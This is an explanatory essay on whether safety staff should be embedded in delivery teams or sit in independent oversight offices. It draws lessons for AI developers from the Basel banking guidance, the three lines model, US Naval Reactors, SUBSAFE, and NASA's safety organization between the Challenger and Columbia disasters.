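# Independent central safety oversight and safety staff embedded in delivery teams: lessons from high-hazard organizations for AI developers

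## Where safety staff can sit and what makes them independent

Organizations that run dangerous technology, such as nuclear operators, airlines, refineries and space agencies, employ people to find out what could go wrong, and so do the companies that train the most capable AI models. These safety staff can work inside the team that builds or operates the technology, under that team's leader. They can also work in a central office outside the delivery line, the chain of managers responsible for producing, launching or operating something on time and within budget. Many organizations combine the two arrangements, and some have moved from one to the other after an accident.

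Suppose that a week before an AI company releases a new model, a safety engineer discovers that the filter meant to block weapons instructions fails when the user writes in Welsh.

If she belongs to the product team, she reports the problem to the team's leader. He can order a fix and delay the release, or he can decide that few people will ever try this in Welsh and release the model. If she objects, the next person up is his own manager, who has promised the same release date to someone else. The team leader is also her reporting line, meaning the person who sets her tasks, pay and promotion. Even if he is fair, she knows when she raises a problem that he will write her performance review.

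If she belongs to a central safety office, she tells the head of safety, who answers to the chief executive and can take the matter to the board. The product leader has no say over her pay. But she found the fault only because the team sent its finished model for a last review. A colleague sitting with the team might have caught it in the spring, when the filter was easier to change. The product leader can also still overrule her unless her office has stop authority, which is the power to halt or refuse an activity without the delivery line's consent.

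### Four arrangements

Embedded safety staff work inside a delivery team and take their instructions from its leader. A committee of the US National Academies described the pure form of this arrangement in the early 1990s, when it examined how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* covers a narrow task, in which people other than the programmers test whether a program matches its specification and does its job. Embedded checkers use the programmers' checklists, attend the same reviews and report to the same level of management. The committee judged that any independence they have comes from their own diligence and integrity, not from the organization's structure.

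Under dual reporting, a safety specialist works in the delivery team but answers to a central safety function as well as, or instead of, the team's manager. The specialist's independence varies widely under this arrangement. If the central function decides pay and promotion while the team assigns daily tasks, the specialist can disagree with the team without putting either at risk. If the team decides pay and promotion, the central function may have little real authority over the specialist, even if it assigns the daily tasks.

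An independent oversight function is a safety body inside the organization but outside the delivery line, with its own reporting line to senior leadership. Its staff know the company's systems, so they learn quickly and cost less than outsiders. They also share an employer, a culture and a profit target with the people they check. The National Academies committee thought this made such teams prone to errors of omission, in which they overlook the same things as their colleagues.

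Oversight can also sit outside the company, with a regulator, a customer or a hired evaluator. For its Trident submarines, the US Navy had one of its laboratories write software and another check it, with separate management and funding. Outside checkers can be less independent than that. The contractors who checked the Shuttle's software worked for different companies from the ones that wrote it, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI developers can follow to meet their duties under EU law, sets a stricter test. An "independent external" party must be free of the developer's control in reaching its conclusions and must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, so an evaluator that relied on one developer's fees would not qualify.

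### The parts of independence

Safety staff can therefore be independent in some ways and not in others. The National Academies committee split independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. Banking supervisors have gone further, with detailed guidance on how a bank should protect its chief risk officer, the executive who oversees risk-taking across the bank. The table lists seven parts of independence alongside the guidance in *Corporate governance* (2026) from the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors.

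| Part | What to ask | What the Basel Committee recommends for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who hires the head of safety, and who can dismiss them? | The board or its risk committee approves both. The bank announces a removal publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor. |
| Budget | Who controls the money, and can the delivery line divert it? | The board or its risk committee approves the budget. |
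| Pay and promotion | Who judges the staff, and by what measure? | Pay does not depend on the business line under review. Staff succeed or fail mainly on their own objectives. |
| Access to information | What can they see without the team's permission? | All necessary information, and every business line that could create material risk. |
| Technical competence | Can they test a claim themselves? | Experienced staff who know the products and are able and willing to challenge the business. |
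| Stop authority | What can they halt, and who can reverse it? | No general power to stop. Some banks give the chief risk officer a veto over loans. |
| Route to the board | Can they reach it without going through an executive they criticize? | Direct reporting, unrestricted access, and meetings without executive directors in the room. |

An organization can grant safety staff some kinds of independence and withhold others. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director. But the program provided part of the money for the office's software checks. The National Academies committee saw a risk that a program could divert such funds before the checkers finished, or use them to pressure the checkers.

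Managerial independence includes working practices that an organization chart does not show. The committee wanted checkers to choose for themselves which parts of a system to examine, which methods to use, and which problems to pursue. It also wanted them to present findings to the developers and senior management at the same time. If a finding goes to the developers first, it can reach senior management in a milder form.

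An organization can mandate a reporting line more easily than it can mandate access to information or competence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, reports a common complaint that risk departments may not realize they see only what the business chooses to show them. This can happen even to a department with its own budget and a position close to the board. Competence can also conflict with independence, because the people who understand a product best have usually worked on it. The Basel Committee sees benefits in rotating bank staff between business and risk roles, but says that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run.

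Independence also depends on tools. The National Academies committee wanted checkers to have their own test software where possible, and to run extra tests on any tools they borrowed from the developers, because a fault in a shared tool can hide the same error from both groups. The European Commission's code for AI developers lists computing power, along with staff, money and information, among the resources that people responsible for managing risk need. A safety team without computing power has to rely on other people's test results.

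### Owning, advising, checking and stopping

"Responsible for safety" can describe at least four jobs, and the Welsh filter involves all of them. The risk owner, most naturally the product leader or someone above him, decides whether the company can live with the fault and answers for that decision. An adviser may, for example, suggest a way to repair the filter. A checker who did not build the repair confirms that it works. Someone may also have the authority to block the model's release on Monday, even if the product leader objects.

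The best-known scheme for keeping such jobs apart is the three lines model. Its origins are unclear. Schuett traces the first explicit mention to about 2003, in either British financial regulation or an academic paper, and says the model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In the Basel Committee's version, the first line is the business units, which take risks and are accountable for them. The second line is the risk management and compliance departments, which measure and monitor those risks and challenge the business units over them. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

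The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, loosened the model in 2020. The lines are roles rather than departments, and one team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. The IIA also stated that people in second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of how managers reach decisions. Only internal audit counts as independent, and it stays so by making no management decisions and giving no assurance on anything it has recently run. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new text replaced the 2020 paper on July 8, 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new text keeps the core structure and has more discussion of accountability, independence and coordination.

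The European Commission's code applies much the same division to AI. Executives who run research or product development own the risks their work creates. A different executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the management of those risks. An audit function or its equivalent gives assurance to the board or another independent body, and a board committee or similar body oversees the whole arrangement. Having one executive both advise and check is efficient, but it means the same office may help design a safeguard and then assess it.

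The IIA's model does not treat stopping an activity as a separate function. "Challenge" can mean anything from expressing doubt to refusing, so an organization that wants refusals to be binding has to say so separately and decide what form they should take. The Basel Committee discusses chief risk officers who sit on the committee that approves loans. They learn a lot there, but they are badly placed to criticize a loan later if they helped approve it. Some banks therefore let the risk officer veto loans but not approve them, so that the officer does not share responsibility for the loans the bank makes.

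A technical authority, the person or body that owns the technical requirements, has a different kind of power. Only it may approve departures from them. If the company had required its filter to work in every language the model can write, the product leader would need the technical authority's permission to release it with the Welsh fault. He would still own the release and its schedule, but he could not relax the requirement in order to meet the schedule.

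The three lines model is common, but how well it works is uncertain. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries that Schuett cites, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. Yet he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the fall in risk was not measured directly. Critics also say that second-line staff drift toward the attitudes of the profit-seekers they work beside, that they often lack the skill to challenge them, and that having three layers of people in charge can leave nobody feeling responsible. Schuett takes these as reasons to implement the model carefully, not to drop it. The model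 is best understood as a way to describe who does what, and it does not specify how far from the delivery line any particular safety engineer should sit.

### The case for distance and the case for closeness

The basic case for independence is that production pressure can gradually erode safety even when nobody behaves badly. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012), written after Woods advised the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, describes how this happens. Deadlines and budgets press every day, while safety is a long-term goal that rarely does, so people working hard to meet a date repeatedly give up a little safety margin. The signs are faint and scattered across departments, and the people who made each decision are poorly placed to see the pattern. Someone from outside the delivery line can question assumptions that the team has stopped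 noticing. To keep doing so, Woods argues, a safety organization needs its own money, and leaders chosen by and accountable to someone outside the normal chain of command. Otherwise it will be weakest when schedules are tightest, which is when the organization most needs it. The National Academies committee also warns that checkers who work among the developers feel peer pressure and may approve a faulty group decision without realizing it.

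The basic argument for embedding safety staff is that they know more about what the developers are doing. Air Force representatives told the same committee that the farther checkers sat from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Late findings tend to lead to a patch, a delay or an argument, when earlier ones could have changed the design. Specialists who attend design meetings can also build safety in as the work proceeds, and the committee thought checking was most valuable for this steady exchange with the developers. Woods insists on independence, but he also warns that a safety office with access to senior management can lose touch with operations, and that managers who find it a nuisance can keep it busy counting things that do not matter. Such an office criticizes other people's plans but has nothing to offer when they ask how to make the work safer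 within the time and money they have. He wants safety staff to take part in ordinary decisions, such as whether a system is ready, whether to waive a requirement, and what counts as an anomaly.

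## US Naval Reactors: a central technical authority with its own people in the field

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain and later an admiral, founded it in the late 1940s and ran it for 34 years. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia cited it as a model for NASA. It has a powerful headquarters and keeps its own people in the shipyards that work on its reactors. But headquarters is also responsible for getting those reactors built, so the office runs delivery itself rather than overseeing it from outside.

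### One director, from design to disposal

The office belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. In the Navy, it is part of Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains ships, but its director also reports to the Navy's top officer and can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy. In the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories that design the reactors, the director is a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration.

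When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan set the office's structure in Executive Order 12344, which Congress later put into law. The director, a four-star admiral, serves for eight years. This is the longest fixed term in the American military, according to NASA (2003), which compared the office with the Space Shuttle program. Steven Krahn, a former engineer at the office, recalls in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that Rickover thought the ordinary Navy posting of three or four years was too short to master nuclear work. The current director, Admiral William Houston, told senators in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2024) that he was in his first year, so his term should run until about 2032.

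The director is responsible for a reactor throughout its life. Briefing slides from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, the formal name of the whole enterprise, list research, design, construction, maintenance and disposal among his duties, along with choosing the officers who run the reactors and training the crews. In 2003 he had about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. Two laboratories with about 5,500 staff designed the reactors. Private companies ran the laboratories for a fixed fee, with no bonuses that might tempt them to rush.

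### How a thin valve reaches the admiral

Suppose shipyard workers overhauling a submarine install a cooling-system valve whose wall is slightly thinner than the specification allows. The shipyard is behind schedule and wants to keep the valve.

Naval Reactors has between 6 and 20 representatives at a shipyard. Most are naval officers who once operated reactors as enlisted sailors. They watch work on any of the three daily shifts, usually without warning. One of them might find that a valve doesn't match its paperwork. If she thinks the work is unsafe, she can stop it immediately. Otherwise she writes a deficiency report, and the shipyard manager has a week to say what he will do about it. At the program's training reactors, if a field representative orders a reactor shut down, it cannot restart until the director agrees. Representatives seldom have to use their power to stop work, because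 the sites prefer to stop a doubtful job themselves.

Her boss, the head of the field office, reports to the director in Washington. He writes to the director every two weeks and speaks with him privately at least as often. The submarine's captain also writes to the director, monthly during an overhaul, so the shipyard does not control what headquarters hears. The shipyard does not control the field representative's career either. According to Krahn, headquarters picked its best engineers for these posts. Before they could run a field office, they had to spend one or two years as assistants in one and take written and oral exams. After a limited time in the field they returned to headquarters, where a successful representative could expect a senior job.

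The shipyard still wants to keep the valve, so one of the laboratories works out whether it would hold. The laboratory has to reach its own recommendation without first asking headquarters what answer it would accept. If any of its engineers disagree, the recommendation must include their view and explain why the laboratory did not follow it.

At headquarters the recommendation goes to the engineer in charge of that kind of valve. She consults colleagues, drafts a reply, and sends copies to everyone who has to agree to it. Staff call these copies "tissues". A pink one goes to the admiral, who can put the reply on hold. The others might go to the section for fluid systems, the project officer for the submarine, and specialists in materials or reactor safety. Each reviewer has to be satisfied that the reply is sound in their own field and right overall. Anyone who receives a copy can ask her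 to add another reviewer.

If the reviewers cannot agree, their section heads try to settle the matter. If that fails, the dissenters put their case in writing, and the director discusses both sides before he decides or orders more study. Junior people can argue with senior ones partly because naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes, so that a captain's rank does not outweigh an ensign's knowledge of metals. Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he felt uncomfortable when he heard no disagreement about an important decision. The laboratory and shipyard must still object after headquarters has replied if they think the answer is technically wrong.

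### Safety as part of every engineer's job

NASA began studying Naval Reactors in August 2002, six months before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, as part of the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, in which each organization examined the other's safety practices. NASA's team concluded that Naval Reactors had worked safety so thoroughly into ordinary engineering that "a quality or safety office per se is unnecessary". For example, an engineer who writes a letter about a valve remains responsible for the valve's safety even when someone else reviews her work.

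Naval Reactors does have a safety section, whose head is one of 25 section heads who report to the director. Because he manages no reactor system, he has little reason to relax a safety requirement to cut costs. His staff analyze possible accidents and review other sections' proposals, but they have no veto. If they object to a proposal, their objection goes to the director like anyone else's. The head of the safety section scored 2 on the NASA team's independence scale, which runs from 0 to 5. He is outside the chain of people doing the work, but he reports to the head of the program he reviews.

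The office also checks its engineers' work extensively. One laboratory often reviews the other's designs. Each laboratory's safety committees report to its general manager, independently of the managers whose work they examine. A board of experienced officers tests every ship's crew once a year. Over three years around 1990, the field offices carried out 919 formal audits at the laboratories. The engineers responsible for a requirement join the audits at shipyards and training sites, so they learn whether people can follow it. An organization that copied only the absence of a separate safety department would miss most of these checks.

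The director has the final say on all of these checks and also has to deliver reactors, so he is both the technical authority and, in effect, the risk owner. Naval Reactors officials told NASA that because the office manages its own projects, it can keep budget and schedule pressure from affecting safety. But the arrangement also lets one person trade some safety for output. In the early 1950s, the program's first prototype had so many safety interlocks, devices that shut a reactor down automatically, that it could not run. Rickover had some of them disabled. He may well have been right, because the Navy needed a reactor that worked, but nobody else in the office could have overruled him.

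Outsiders check Naval Reactors only occasionally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, reviews new naval designs, and congressional auditors sometimes investigate. Other nuclear programs have found it awkward to combine roles as Naval Reactors does. In September 2003 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, observed that the Department of Energy's roles as owner, customer and regulator sometimes competed, according to the department's *Meeting Summary* (2003). Yet that same month the board praised Naval Reactors for its commitment to protecting the public (DNFSB, 2003). Several of the board's members and staff knew the office well because they had worked for it.

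NASA's evidence has a similar weakness. Its team learned about the office from four meetings and a training seminar, and the office's own head of reactor safety signed off on the factual part of the report. The team described how Naval Reactors is meant to work, but had little chance to see whether it always works that way. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, carried out a more independent check in the early 1990s. It spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and sites, with full access to staff and records, and found no significant deficiencies.

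### SUBSAFE: three offices instead of one

The Navy protects submarines from flooding in a different way. On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but investigators think a pipe joint burst and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that it did not delay the ship, according to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). Fourteen percent of the tested joints were below standard. If the rest were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

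Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program meant only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in. By 2003 the program had three offices doing the jobs that Naval Reactors combines under one director.

| Job | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting cost and schedule | Project officers under the director | Submarine program managers |
| Setting technical requirements | Technical section heads under the director | The Navy's ship engineering directorate |
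| Checking compliance | Field offices and headquarters audits, reporting to the director | The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office |
| Settling a dispute | The director | An assistant secretary of the Navy for new submarines; the head of Naval Sea Systems Command for those in service |

A SUBSAFE program manager can choose among designs that the engineers consider acceptable, but cannot relax a requirement to save time. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, the program manager must show written proof that the work met the requirements, and both the technical authority and the safety office must approve it. Work without records does not count, even if it was done well. NASA (2002), the first report from the exchange, noted that the safety office was fairly resistant to budget pressure because a submarine could not sail without certification. The separation is incomplete,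 however, because the safety office belongs to the same directorate as the managers of submarines already in service, though it does not answer to them.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. Submarines themselves also changed a great deal over those years, and Sullivan does not try to separate the effect of those changes from the effect of SUBSAFE.

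The independent safety office does not explain the whole record, because the Navy set it up only in September 1985, more than 20 years into the program, to strengthen its checks on compliance. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several incidents raised doubts about the quality of SUBSAFE work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a senior review group. The group's review and the office's audits showed that past success had made people complacent and that staff were starting to treat firm standards as goals. The Navy had not lost a certified submarine since the program began, which may have made this slippage harder to notice. One lesson the Navy drew was that safety organizations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure.

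### How much the structure explains

By July 2003, Naval Reactors had put reactors into 210 ships, and its reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 5,400 years. It reported no reactor accidents. That excludes the loss of the submarine Thresher, although investigators think seawater short-circuited electrical equipment and caused a protective shutdown of the reactor, leaving the submarine without propulsion when it needed to climb.

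The record is excellent, but it does not prove that an accident is almost impossible. If accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, 5,400 reactor-years without one is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 1,800 reactor-years. At that rate, the 103 reactors the Navy operated in 2003 would have an accident roughly every 17 years. The true rate may be far lower, but these figures alone are not enough to establish how much lower, or why.

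The comparison with NASA gives one reason to doubt that structure explains most of Naval Reactors' safety record. NASA's team judged that on paper Naval Reactors looked more like the Shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. Naval Reactors and the Shuttle program both settled most technical disputes within their own chain of command, yet the Shuttle program lost two crews. The team did see one structural difference. A Shuttle program manager controlled both the technical requirements and the schedule, while at Naval Reactors the technical section heads reported to the director alongside the project officers, so an engineer who disagreed with a project officer did not have to appeal to that officer.

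The technology also helps, because a naval reactor has wide safety margins and usually gives its operators time to respond, whereas a fault on a Shuttle could destroy it quickly. Each new reactor builds on earlier ones, and the program could learn from the 5,400 reactor-years of operation, experience that NASA could not match. But experience cannot explain the safety record of the early decades, when the reactors were new. The program had its first prototype running within seven years of starting work, and it reported no reactor accidents in those decades either.

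Krahn thinks the program's people are arguably more important than its better-known principles, such as attention to detail. The director personally interviews every officer and engineer before admitting them. Early recruits to headquarters from university programs had to be in the top tenth of their class. Crew members spend six months on theory and six months on a working reactor, and about one in ten fails academically despite strict selection. Those who pass must requalify every two years. Krahn worked for the office and admired it, but his emphasis on people fits the way headquarters operates, since the quality of a letter that passes through a dozen reviewers depends on how good those reviewers are.

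Unusually, the program's laboratories work for nobody else, and many of its main suppliers depend on it for much of their business. Some of its contractors have worked with it for decades. They have little to gain from cutting corners if that loses them the next contract.

It is hard to separate these advantages from the structure, because the office used its powers to create them. For example, Rickover won longer postings for his officers, which ruined their chances of promotion in the rest of the Navy. Some resigned and stayed on as civilians. A central safety office that could not choose its own staff or keep them for long would be much less able to understand what it was checking, even if it had the same place on an organization chart. That suggests the structure mattered a good deal, but nobody has tested this by running the same reactors with the same people under a different structure.

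Even this system has missed serious misconduct. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it disclosed that sailors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on a qualification exam. Investigators found that they had shared answers for at least seven years, and the Navy moved to expel at least 34 of them. Neither case damaged a reactor, but the program relies on written records and exams to judge whether its reactors and crews are safe, and in both cases sailors had made that evidence unreliable. Years of inspections at Charleston did not expose the cheating. The Navy learned of it when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

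## NASA's safety organization between Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers and managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and from Thiokol, which made the boosters, had discussed the launch by teleconference, and nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer.

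The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It called this "the silent safety program" and asked NASA to set up an independent safety office at headquarters, which NASA did in the summer of 1986. After NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators found that the safety staff had again said very little.

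### Silent in 1986

NASA already had the evidence its safety staff needed. On the first nine Shuttle flights, it found one case of O-ring trouble in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to Challenger's last, the twenty-fifth, more than half the flights had O-ring trouble. Nobody had put the data together, though Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the commission that the pattern would have been obvious to anyone who had.

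The paperwork also misled managers. Since 1982 NASA had officially classed the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the Shuttle, but most of the problem reports from Marshall and Thiokol still listed it as having a backup.

The commission put much of the blame on the safety staff's reporting lines. At Kennedy Space Center, most of them reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the Shuttle ready to fly. At Marshall, Bunn reported to the director who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. NASA also had too few safety staff. Its chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. Two of them worked on Shuttle safety and reliability, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. NASA had cut safety jobs after declaring the Shuttle operational in 1982, apparently because managers thought routine flights would need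 less checking.

A better reporting line would not have fixed everything. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report most flight safety problems to the Shuttle program office at Johnson Space Center. Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality assurance submitted that change, and later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

### Buying safety from the people who check you

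The commission wanted an associate administrator for safety who would report directly to the head of NASA, with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency and enough staff to do it. In July 1986 NASA created the post and a safety office, but did not give the associate administrator that authority. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), headquarters wrote safety policy, while the people who inspected hardware and analyzed hazards stayed at the NASA centers, and the programs they checked paid for most of their work.

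A center's safety office operated rather like a contractor to the Shuttle program, which decided how much safety work it could afford and bought that amount from the center under a task agreement. This gave the program the financial control over the people checking its work that the National Academies committee had warned about. Congress's audit agency pointed this out in 1990 and recommended that NASA fund safety centrally. Most of NASA's safety managers seemed to agree, but NASA had still not made the change when Columbia launched.

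| Location | Safety staff in 1986 | Safety staff in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Under the chief engineer, with almost no time for the Shuttle | A separate office that set policy and signed the certificate of flight readiness, but did not run safety work |
| Kennedy | Mostly under the supervisors who prepared the Shuttle for launch | Under the directorate that prepared the Shuttle for launch |
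| Marshall | Under the director who oversaw hardware development | In a central safety office, largely dependent on program money |
| Johnson | Numerous, but without expertise in Marshall's hardware | In a central safety office, largely dependent on program money |

Kennedy had ended up with much the same arrangement that the commission had criticized 17 years earlier.

In 1996 NASA handed most of the Shuttle's daily operation to one contractor, United Space Alliance, which became responsible for production, cost and much of the safety work. NASA moved from "oversight", in which its own people inspected the work, to "insight", in which they mostly reviewed the contractor's data. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced people took over some of their management posts. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia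 Accident* (Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 2004) concludes that NASA's system safety program had kept its name while most of its important functions disappeared or went to contractors.

Some outside reviewers did not see the danger at first. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, judged in November 1996 that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team told NASA that its safety organization was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed that a launch require three "keys", held by NASA, the contractor, and an independent safety body, which would have given the safety body real authority to stop a launch.

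Headquarters already signed the certificate of flight readiness, so on paper it could refuse to sign. But the safety organization couldn't do detailed analyses of its own, so its staff could only accept the program's analysis or object in a meeting where the program nearly always had more data.

Much of what headquarters knew came through one man at Johnson. He was chief of the Space Shuttle Division in the center's safety office, where he worked for the center's safety director. He was also the Shuttle program's manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance, and he ran the prelaunch safety review on behalf of headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted four roles in all, across the center, the program and headquarters. He therefore gave safety advice to both the program and headquarters, and his prelaunch briefings to headquarters, which were meant to be independent,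 in effect assessed his own work. NASA's inspector general had criticized the overlap in March 2001.

The Shuttle program manager was formally responsible for the Shuttle's safety and had a safety staff of one. The program could also waive technical requirements. By 2003 NASA listed 4,222 Shuttle hazards in its most serious categories, those that could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

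### Columbia: proving danger without pictures

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day.

By Columbia's last flight, foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years, and the program had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two flights earlier, foam from the same part of the tank as the piece that hit Columbia had struck a booster. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers justified launching by restating old assessments, and nobody challenged them. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team asked to see that justification and called it "lousy" in an email.

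A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Shuttle managers turned them down because they had already decided that the strike did not endanger the flight. To change the managers' minds, the engineers would have had to show that it did, and for that they needed the pictures. The board thought managers should instead have had to show that Columbia was safe.

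The engineers had to rely on a computer model called Crater, which estimates damage from small debris. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for. The Boeing staff in Houston who ran it had recently taken over from a more experienced group in California, and this was their first mission without that group's guidance. The shuttle program had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk. Neither the engineers nor their managers asked the California group for help, and the safety staff did not step in.

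The team's first briefing took 40 minutes, but the mission management team heard the findings as a three-minute summary. A slide from the longer briefing mentioned the difference in size only at the bottom. Other engineers emailed one another about their worries and ran after-hours simulations of landings with blown tires, but their concerns never reached the managers in charge.

NASA had corrected one fault from 1986 by including safety staff on the Debris Assessment Team, in the engineering room that supported the mission, and on the mission management team. But according to the board, they were "largely silent" because they lacked skills and resources independent of the program. That explanation fits what happened, since a safety officer who disputed the Crater results would have needed someone to run a better test. Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, killing its crew of seven.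 Investigators later fired foam at panels from the front edge of a Shuttle wing to test its effect. The board argued that in a strong safety culture, NASA's own safety experts would have had the authority to run such tests before the accident.

### What the board recommended

The board concluded that the Shuttle program had too many responsibilities. It controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, so managers who needed a launch could also relax the rules blocking it. The board recommended three organizational changes.

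First, NASA should create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control requirements and waivers, run its own hazard analyses, verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. The last power mattered because NASA recorded foam strikes in its main problem database only if someone had formally declared them anomalies, which hid how common the strikes were.

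Second, the headquarters safety office should have its own funding and direct authority over everyone in the Shuttle's safety organization. The Rogers Commission had asked for something close to this in 1986.

Third, NASA should rebuild the office responsible for making the parts of the Shuttle work together. That office did not cover the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. Responsibility for foam passed between the office for the orbiter and the office for the tank, and sometimes nobody classed lost foam as an anomaly.

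The board also criticized NASA for separating system safety from mainstream engineering, which left safety engineers with little influence over design. Its proposed technical authority would give the power to refuse to engineers who understood the hardware, an idea the board took partly from the Navy's submarine programs. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks US Air Force rockets from design to launch. About 2.9 percent of the launches Aerospace checked failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. This comparison does not separate the effect of the checks from differences in the rockets and in how much customers spent on them.

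The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations, and Warwick reported at the time that 15 of them had to be in place before the Shuttle flew again. Those 15 mostly dealt with the foam and the damage it could do. NASA needed a plan for the organizational changes before the next flight but could complete them later. The board warned that people inside NASA would resist the changes.

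### The technical authority and its revision

In the summer of 2003, before the board had finished its report, NASA announced the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia. The center's specialists run their own tests and analyses of difficult problems across the agency, and the programs they examine do not control their budget. An engineer who doubts a program's answer can take the problem to them. The safety staff had lacked this kind of independent analysis when they needed to assess Crater. But the center only advises and cannot control requirements or stop a launch, so NASA still needed a technical authority.

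By early 2005 NASA had planned an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, who would delegate his power to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. The warrant holder for a system would approve its technical requirements, changes to them, and the plans for verifying that the system met them. Warrant holders had managers and budgets separate from the programs. They relied on "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the projects.

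NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to look for weaknesses in this plan. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, started from four ways the authority could fail: it could approve something unsafe, block something safe and lose support, take too long, or make good decisions that had too little effect on what people built. They checked each person's duties for ways these failures could arise and found about 250 risks.

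They then built a computer model of the Shuttle program in which pressure to launch, safety budgets, staff skills, complacency and accidents affected one another. They ran it 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although its effectiveness slowly declined as success made people complacent. In the others, it started well but collapsed. Overloaded staff investigated problems less carefully, accidents followed, and the authority lost credibility. By the time managers gave safety more money, the warrant holders had too little influence to use it well and began issuing many waivers to keep the Shuttle flying.

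The three-in-four success rate depends on how the researchers built the model and which assumptions they tried, so it may not be the authority's real chance of success. They based the model on accident reports, books, interviews and their own experience of NASA, and the program they were studying helped pay for the research. The analysis is more useful for showing how an independent authority might fail and which signs would appear first. In the model, a growing number of waivers was a late warning, because it became noticeable only when risk was already rising fast. A backlog of unresolved problems appeared sooner. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit NASA's best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

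Their most practical criticism was that NASA had protected the warrant holders from budget and schedule pressure but had not protected the trusted agents, who still had project work to do. The authority also depended on safety analyses by NASA and contractor staff outside its control. Even a completely independent warrant holder could make a bad decision if a harried project engineer had left something out.

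Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) noted in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA’s Constellation* that NASA's system of warrant holders was already changing quickly in the summer of 2005. In 2006 NASA dropped that system and ran technical authority through the engineering organizations at its centers. The directors of those organizations report to the center's director, not to a program manager. NASA later set up parallel authorities for safety and for crew health. Under these rules the program manager still owns the risk, but cannot accept a risk to human life unless the technical authorities agree.

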